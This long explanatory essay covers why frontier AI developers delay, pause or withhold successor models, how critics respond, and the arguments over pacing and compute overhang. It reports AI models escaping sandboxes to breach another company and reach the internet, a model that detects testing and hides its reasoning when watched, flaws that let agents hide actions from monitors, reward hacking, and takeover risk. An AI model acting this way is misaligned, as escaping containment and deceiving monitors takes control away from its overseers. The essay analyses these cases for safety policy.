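# Why frontier AI developers delay or withhold larger successor models, and how critics respond

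## How a frontier model is built, and the points at which it can be held back

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. These companies compete to build stronger models, but occasionally one of them delays training a model, stops the training partway, or finishes the model and keeps it from the public, usually citing safety. OpenAI first did this with a text generator called GPT-2 in 2019, and between August and November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of such steps. Some critics think the delays are too short to matter, while others think they give an advantage to rivals or to China, or doubt that safety is the real motive. Critics have also argued since the public debate began that a company can hold back its next model and still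 keep building riskier products on the models it already has.

### From pretraining to product

In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a deliberately simplified account of how a model comes about. The developer builds a very large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge and unstructured body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out the abilities that the model has picked up. Pretraining is one exercise repeated at enormous scale. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really did come next gets a slightly higher probability. Progress shows up as a fall in log-perplexity, the average prediction error on text that the model has not seen.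 For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Nobody picks the abilities that emerge from this process, and Pachocki stresses that they are hard to predict from the number alone.

Pretraining is slow and expensive. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it can take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant, and post-training turns it into one. In reinforcement learning, the main post-training technique, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software strengthens whatever led to high scores.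 Developers also use this stage to teach models to reason at length and use tools.

The developer's own staff then test the model, and outside safety groups often do too. This testing happens at several points, not only just before release. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sealed computing environments called sandboxes, with no live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get access in external deployment. OpenAI relies most heavily on containment in the research stage because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to pursue what developers and users intend.

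The early points at which a model can be held back matter because it can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026 two models under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Development also continues after release, and this work does not need a new round of pretraining. The developer and its customers build downstream applications, which are products or services that run on an already trained model. With enough surrounding software (prompts, memory, a browser, a code editor), the model becomes an agent that takes many steps towards a goal.

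### What makes a successor "larger"

A model's size and capability often increase together, but capability can also rise through better methods, with or without more computing power. People on all sides nonetheless speak of the "larger" or "next" model as if size and capability were the same thing. Sam Altman was already playing down size in April 2023, as Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*. Results the following year supported him, at least for a time. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the company's previous top model, Claude 3.0 Opus, on a number of benchmarks, and its output cost a fifth as much, at $15 per million tokens against $75. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI, describes similar results at Google.

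On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from teaching models to reason. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, and Pachocki dates the company's breakthroughs in mathematics to a model at about 0.76. Scores from different years are not fully comparable, since OpenAI may have changed how it splits text into tokens. Even so, a rule that restrained only pretraining would probably have allowed most of the gains of 2023 to 2025. A "larger successor" is therefore best understood as a more capable model, whatever mix of hardware and method produced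 it.

### Five kinds of restraint

In headlines, "pause" and "slowdown" tend to refer to any of five different actions. These occur at different points in the sequence above, and each lets other parts of the process continue.

The earliest point at which a developer can hold back a model is before pretraining, when the model does not yet exist. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would move the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. WSOC-TV reported the announcement in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

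A developer can also pause a run, which means stopping training that is already under way. In August 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy and used the time to harden its research systems. PYMNTS, in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, also reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, a postponement with no fixed end.

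Once a model is trained, the developer can still delay internal use by keeping its own staff from using the model for a particular purpose. Under an experimental rule that Anthropic announced alongside its training delay, the company will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Business Standard, in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, reports that Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

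Withholding release is the most familiar way to hold a model back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in accurately reporting its actions to them. Earlier that year, Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public, then released a version some months later, as KBC noted in *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*.

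A developer can still use a model it withholds. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished the large Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it in-house, and used it to generate training data and score outputs for the smaller Sonnet. If the report is right, Opus influenced a model the public used without being released itself. Understanding AI gives a commercial reason for such a choice: a big model costs more to run, so a company that can pass most of its abilities to a cheaper one has little reason to sell it.

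Last, a developer can accept a capability limit, a promise not to exceed some measured level until it has met a stated condition. An industry-wide limit is still a proposal. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November 2026 for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

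Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Postponing one model's pretraining by six weeks fits this definition of pacing. The demand that started the public argument three and a half years earlier went much further.

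### The open letter of March 2023

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They eventually numbered 31,810 and included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

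The signatories argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted powerful systems to be built only when there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Because nobody was planning that carefully, they called for a pause while laboratories and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If that did not happen, they wanted governments to impose one. The signatories also answered "That point is now" to OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems.

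In terms of the five acts, this was a call to postpone pretraining and to pause any run that had already passed GPT-4. It did not call for any of the later acts. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stated that companies could keep using and selling systems already on the market, and the signatories wanted research to continue on making existing models safer and more accurate.

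Few people expected the pause to happen. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one, and Fortune (2023) quoted his reason: "if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" The institute also suspected that competitive pressure kept laboratories from stopping alone, though they would welcome a pause, and it hoped that a joint public commitment would lift that pressure. He and the institute differed on whether anyone could bring about such a commitment. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought only governments could, and that it would be terrible policy. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-funded think tank, warned that a pause would let China gain ground. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported both reactions. On China, the institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, which is plausible for a single pause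 but much less so for a series of them.

Amodei did not sign. In his September 2026 essay, he grants that slowing down can be worthwhile but questions what anyone would have done with the extra time in 2023. He argues that models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like doing human psychology on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it applies less to the other things the signatories wanted time for, such as auditing rules and public regulators, which do not depend on having a dangerous model to study.

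### Altman's reply

On 13 April 2023, Fridman asked Altman about the letter during an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Altman joined by video. Altman said an earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and we won't be for some time", he said, and in that sense the letter was "sort of silly". But he said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", which he thought had "all sorts of safety issues that are important to address" and which the letter had "totally left out" (BigDATAwire, 2023).

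Altman's answer covers both questions in the later dispute. The first is whether a developer should hold back its next model, and the second is how to judge everything it builds on the current one. He responded to the first by stating a fact about OpenAI's schedule, and he raised the second himself, as a criticism of people who wanted him to slow down.

It is hard to tell whether the statement about GPT-5 described restraint, and it was not a promise. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported it alongside a February analysis in which Morgan Stanley inferred from chip sales that GPT-5 training had begun. In May Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train the model within the next six months. In June he said the company was still looking for the new ideas it would need, and he also mentioned safety audits. Taken at face value,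 the statement meant that OpenAI would wait about as long as the signatories had asked. But outsiders could not verify it, it did not bind rivals such as Google, which was working on its Gemini model, and OpenAI gave up nothing by waiting if it was not ready to train GPT-5.

Altman did not elaborate on the "other things." The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which OpenAI had announced in March and which connected GPT-4 to the internet and to outside software. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) noted that developers could write plugins that let GPT-4 take actions on a user's behalf as well as generate text. These plugins were an early form of what the industry now sells as agents, and the signatories' proposed pause would not have covered them.

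Gizmodo, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, called the reply "something of a non-answer" and read the remark about GPT-4 as an admission that OpenAI was releasing changes before it had settled whether they were safe. That reading is harsh but has some basis. Altman did say that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, and that OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, as Fox News reported in *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*. The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that he signed at the end of May, covered in Meyer's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), did not call for a pause.

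### The objection from present harms

Others had complained before Altman that the letter overlooked existing systems. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell rejected the letter in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group that Gebru founded. The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models. They wrote that it fed hype about imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They named three: exploiting workers and taking data en masse to build the products, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell also said, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

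The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too and that nobody had to choose. It answered Mitchell's question by proposing the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power, which was reasonable in 2023 but would have missed much of what came next. The charge that the letter addressed none of the existing harms is somewhat overstated, since the signatories also asked for watermarking, audits and legal liability, and the four critics said they agreed with some of this. But the critics were right about the central demand, because a pause on training would not have changed any product already on sale.

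Their complaint only partly resembles Altman's. He was discussing hazards in what OpenAI would build next on GPT-4, which he wanted developers to manage more cautiously as capabilities grew. Gebru and her co-authors were concerned with people whom AI companies had already harmed, and they did not trust the companies to put it right. They wanted the law to require developers to disclose their training data and model architectures and take responsibility for their products' outputs. OpenAI had just left both the data and the architecture out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety.

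## The argument for delaying training so that safety work can catch up

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, nobody could point to a model that had caused serious trouble on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were both arguing for slower development, and much of their evidence came from inside their own companies. Their argument has three premises:

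1. Developers are making models more capable faster than they are getting better at aligning and monitoring them.
2. Developers can use extra time now to make later models safer.
3. Delaying a training run gives them extra time.

If all three premises are true, a developer that delays a training run ends up with safer models than it would otherwise have had. The delay may still not be worthwhile if, for example, it slows medical research or lets rivals gain ground. The premises can also be true only to a small degree. A six-week delay could gain a little time for safety work, and that time could do a little good, without changing the overall risk much.

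### Why Amodei and Pachocki want to slow down

Amodei came to this position quickly. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic still held that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he named two things that had changed his mind.

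One reason, Amodei wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models had become good at helping to build their successors. The other was the July incident, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same disposition might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he asked every frontier developer to act as if the July incident had been its own.

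He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models about how training succeeds and how it goes wrong. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the chance of disaster.

If researchers can learn more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023 because the newer models are more capable, they should learn still more from the models of 2027. By this reasoning, a developer could always find a reason to put off slowing down for another year. Amodei's argument requires a period in which models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. His 6 to 12 months is in effect a rough estimate of when that period ends, and the case for slowing down in late 2026, rather than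 a year earlier or later, depends heavily on it.

In the November follow-up, Amodei gave three reasons for still opposing a complete stop: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Six days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's chief scientist reached a similar conclusion with a more technical argument. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He sees the central difficulty as generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations unlike any in that training. He describes two families of methods for instilling good behaviour and a weakness in each.

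Developers can reward a model for behaving well during reinforcement learning. This works in the average case, but it depends on training having covered the right situations. The agents in the July incident followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Developers can also try to build on the good conduct a model absorbs from its pretraining data. But when they later train the model hard on very difficult tasks, it can learn to use its well-meaning thoughts to excuse whatever achieves the goal.

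Pachocki thinks that checking whether alignment has worked is arguably more important at present than the alignment methods themselves, because no satisfactory theory predicts how a model will generalise. This checking is getting harder, and he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards, though his phrase "for much longer" allows for some more fast scaling first. He is still directing OpenAI's research towards automating AI research, which he considers the only way to stay at the frontier.

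### What the two companies stopped

OpenAI acted first, with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning that it disclosed on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Altman described the pause as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

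While its largest planned run stayed on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence about how its models behaved. Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. The company used the time to isolate its research environments more strictly and extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to halt the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so the safeguards will continue to slow OpenAI somewhat after the pause ends.

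On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training run that the company had meant to keep offline. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that its safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

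During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engineers repaired the flaws and cut frontier training off from the internet. Before the pause ended, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It later said that the September pause had come "at a real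 competitive cost", but gave no figure.

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January. Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, and no incident prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes what the company is doing in the meantime. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has built highly restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. On alignment, it is improving its pretraining data and the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Before adopting major new algorithms, it checks whether they would make models harder to monitor.

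Anthropic's delay applies to one large pretraining run and does not affect most of the company's other work. Smaller-scale research continues, as it did at OpenAI in August, and Anthropic released new models in November, shortly before the announcement.

### Are capabilities outrunning safety?

The best outside evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities and risks. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In a report of 5 November 2026, they concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty interval for their estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The low end of that interval matches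 the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The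 second reason is fair for a safety-minded company to give, but readers still have to rely on METR's word.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic's internal models, without which the faster trend isn't clear. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be described as one large step, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. METR also measured progress by scores on well-defined tests, and a model that improves twice as fast on those does not necessarily become dangerous twice as fast. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, draw this distinction in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with colleagues. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but are less sure how much it will accelerate capabilities or whether it will pose severe risks.

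The claim that capabilities are advancing faster than safety compares two rates, but METR measured only the rate for capabilities. There is no accepted index of alignment to compare with the index of capabilities. The evidence on alignment consists of whether particular tools work better or worse than before.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's own evaluations show an important way of monitoring models becoming steadily less reliable. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of bad intent. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the content of the reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own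 reasoning, and stronger pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning out.

In tests of Astra, for example, the model could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In a separate pilot review, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the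 findings.

Views on alignment itself are more mixed. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, and that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer disagreed that the main problems were close to solved. Both men changed their minds before the July incident, and evidence of that kind ought to matter to such an estimate.

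Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, an important alignment technique, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In November lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

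The claim that capabilities are outrunning safety is therefore better supported for monitoring than for alignment. If the main monitoring method is becoming less reliable, the gap widens however fast capabilities grow, whether or not METR's factor of two is right. Alignment seems to be improving in everyday use, but people disagree about whether the improvement will hold in unfamiliar situations, where nobody can yet measure it reliably. Pachocki forecasts that AI may drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027 and outpace work on monitoring, so he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity.

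### Can developers turn time into safety?

Delaying training clearly helps security work, because vulnerabilities are specific flaws that engineers can find and repair, and they can repair more of them with more time and staff. In 11 days in September, OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in its own systems and in widely used software. Anthropic's 18,000 fixes are similar evidence, although it is unclear from that number how many of the flaws were serious.

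The August pause gave less protection than OpenAI had hoped. The company spent those weeks hardening its research environments and expanding its monitoring, but in September a model still got past these defenses. According to NDTV Profit, an automated shutdown did not trigger, and staff ended the exercise by hand two and a half hours after they received the alert. OpenAI's August standard had been to pause within 30 minutes if there was any doubt. During the second pause, the company improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. This history can be read as evidence that pauses work, since each one led to repairs, or that a developer cannot tell in advance when it has paused for long enough. Both readings seem right given what OpenAI knew at the time.

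Alignment is harder, because researchers can only study the models they have. In an older essay, the blog Cold Takes compares the problem to testing medicine on animals. Its *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses the term "lab mice problem" for the question of whether good behaviour in AIs with less than human ability tells us much about later AIs with more. It also describes a "King Lear problem", named after the king who had to guess how his daughters would treat him once he had given them power. An AI may behave well while people are in charge but differently once they aren't, and nobody can cleanly test the second situation beforehand.

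Amodei could reply that current models are now much more like the future models that safety researchers worry about. They already deceive, cheat on tests and act in groups, so researchers no longer have to imagine these behaviours. This is a good reply to the claim that researchers can learn nothing from current models. It is weaker against Pachocki's point about generalisation, because a fix that works on one generation of models may fail on the next for reasons that did not exist before. One example is stronger models' ability to reason without writing anything down, which researchers could not have studied properly in models that lacked it.

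Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been tied to progress in capabilities. Human feedback training was central to making early AI assistants useful, and developers could not read a chain of thought until they had built models that reason in words. He also doubts that anyone will soon develop a good theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, a long stop would delay some safety tools as well as the dangers. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued similarly in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research depends on feedback from real systems, so a pause would leave researchers working on outdated models and lower the quality of their work.

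This objection is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic still has its existing models, including ones stronger than most outsiders can use, and it is putting more people to work on them. Its alignment researchers have probably not learned everything they can from those models. Belrose's objection would start to matter if a delay lasted long enough for them to do so.

Pachocki says the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders need them. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders need powerful, aligned AI to secure critical infrastructure before attackers reach it, so a delay would take time from them too. He does not think this justifies racing ahead whatever the risk, and existing models can already do a lot of the work, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's repairs showed. To deal with this conflict,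 Fist and his colleagues would encourage companies to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI, if automated research came close to posing severe risks. They remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly.

Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build very powerful AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it could not. Amodei partly answers this by arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. But this shows only that good choices reduce the risk. Amodei also claims that the right choices can make it "very small", but he gives no separate argument for that.

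The gap matters because Amodei's plan for the worst case is to stop if building safely turns out to be impossible. Anthropic would have to recognise that situation while it was still in control, and the tests and monitors it would mainly rely on to do so seem to be weakening. Mowshowitz still thinks the world needs much more time, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. He and Amodei agree that developers should slow down, but they disagree about how far current methods are from being good enough, and so about how much extra time would make a difference.

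### Compute overhang

A delay might also gain less time than its full length, because chip makers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods in the meantime. When the delay ends, the developer can start with a larger run than it could have managed before, and capabilities may jump. The unused computing power and know-how that build up during the delay are called a compute overhang.

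Belrose objected in 2023 that once a pause ended, developers would quickly train much more powerful models using everything that had accumulated in the meantime. She thought this would make a sudden takeoff more likely, with one AI or a handful of them gaining great power before anyone could adapt. A jump in capability would also skip some of the intermediate models that researchers can learn from when progress is gradual.

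The size of the effect depends on the length of the delay. If the computing power available for a run grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a delay of $d$ years lets the developer start with $g^d$ times as much as it would have had. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four- to five-fold a year. With $g = 4$, a six-week delay gives

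$$4^{6/52} \approx 1.17,$$

or about 17% more compute. The table shows the same calculation for other delays and growth rates.

| Length of delay | 3-fold growth a year | 4-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 6 weeks | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 6 months | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 2 years | 9 | 16 | 25 |

Better methods add to this. If they made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, while the amount of compute also grew fourfold every year, effective compute would grow by a factor of $12^{6/52}$, or about 1.33, in six weeks. These figures probably overstate the overhang from Anthropic's delay, since it is still using its chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

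A 17% increase is small compared with the usual growth in compute from one large model to the next. If a developer usually starts a major pretraining run every six months and compute grows four-fold a year, each run uses about twice the compute of the one before. Delaying one run by six weeks raises that factor from 2 to about 2.35, a difference that a safety team would notice but that is far from a sudden takeoff.

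If developers stopped training completely for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would have 4 to 16 times as much compute when they resumed. The overhang is therefore largest for delays long enough to allow real progress on alignment. The delays developers have actually made are too short to produce much overhang or much progress.

People who favour a pause reply that the jump, by itself, would only return developers to roughly where they would have been without one. It would cancel the time gained and make progress faster at the end, but it would not bring dangerous capabilities forward. Researchers would also keep what they learned during the pause. And chip makers might invest less if their biggest customers stopped training larger models, which would leave fewer unused chips when the pause ended.

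Another answer is that the objection assumes a badly designed pause that ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. If a pause ended only when developers could show they could control the next models, a jump would be less dangerous. Governments could also raise a limit on training compute in steps. Large data centres are hard to hide, and defenders of a pause often compare controlling them to controlling nuclear material. This answer works only if some authority can enforce the limit for long enough, which Belrose doubted. She expected a partial pause to push research underground or into countries with looser rules.

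Pacing avoids part of the problem because development continues. A developer that trains a slightly stronger model every few months never builds up a large overhang, and researchers still get intermediate models. But the limit has to stay in place. If the industry slowed for two years and then dropped the limit, it would have the same chips available as after a pause of similar effect.

### Why six weeks might be worth only a few days

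Anthropic's six-week delay may be larger than it looks. If capabilities are growing at twice the earlier rate, as METR estimates, six weeks now bring as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2024 and 2025, or between about 8 and 18 weeks across METR's interval. Amodei also considers six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones.

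Progress continues during the six-week delay, so these comparisons give the wrong answer. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, modelled the effect of the delay in December 2026. Its median estimate was that Anthropic's postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the announced 42 days.

Part of the shortfall arises because Anthropic has to postpone only the progress that depends on the new pretrained model. Staff can still improve existing models through post-training, which accounted for nearly all of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and test ideas at small scale for the January run. That run will then start with somewhat more compute and better methods, so Anthropic may recover some of the lost time. If a quarter of its progress depended on the new run, the 42-day delay would shrink to 10.5 days, and if it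 later made up three quarters of that lag, about 2.6 days would remain. These fractions are illustrative and are not evidence of what the forecasters assumed, but they show that an effect of a few days doesn't require unusual circumstances. Rivals who keep training could reduce the effect further.

The estimate is rough. Nobody has observed how a six-week gap in pretraining affects a frontier developer's progress, and the forecast depends on guesses about how much AI research speeds itself up. If new pretrained models have become more important again, as OpenAI's perplexity scores since GPT-5.3 suggest, the true effect could be several times larger. Even then, it would be a couple of weeks at most, far short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

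So the delay gains little time. It makes more sense as a requirement that developers finish certain safety work before they start the run. If Anthropic's weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, and its training tasks reward cheating less, the next model will be safer even if it reaches a dangerous level only two days later than it otherwise would have. This narrower argument depends on the quality of the safety work and who checks it, not on how many weeks the delay lasts.

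At present Anthropic mostly checks its own delay and the safety work done during it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A share prospectus of 26 October, in which false statements carry legal risk, gives some independent reason to believe that the delay is real. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently postponed a pretraining run "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. But the prospectus cannot show whether the security and alignment work succeeded. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has said it is giving such access to six METR staff. Mowshowitz, who supports the idea, reports that the access has so far fallen short of what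 the company promised, partly because Anthropic also wants to protect its intellectual property.

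## Keeping a new model out of the work of building its successor

On the day Anthropic announced a six-week delay for a model it has not yet built, Amodei also announced a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research on making later models more capable. For the same purpose, he wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer.

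### The loop

After a developer finishes a model, its researchers use it to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next one. If it speeds up their work, the next model arrives sooner, and if that model is also better at research, the one after it arrives sooner still. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress can slow even as AI does more of the work.

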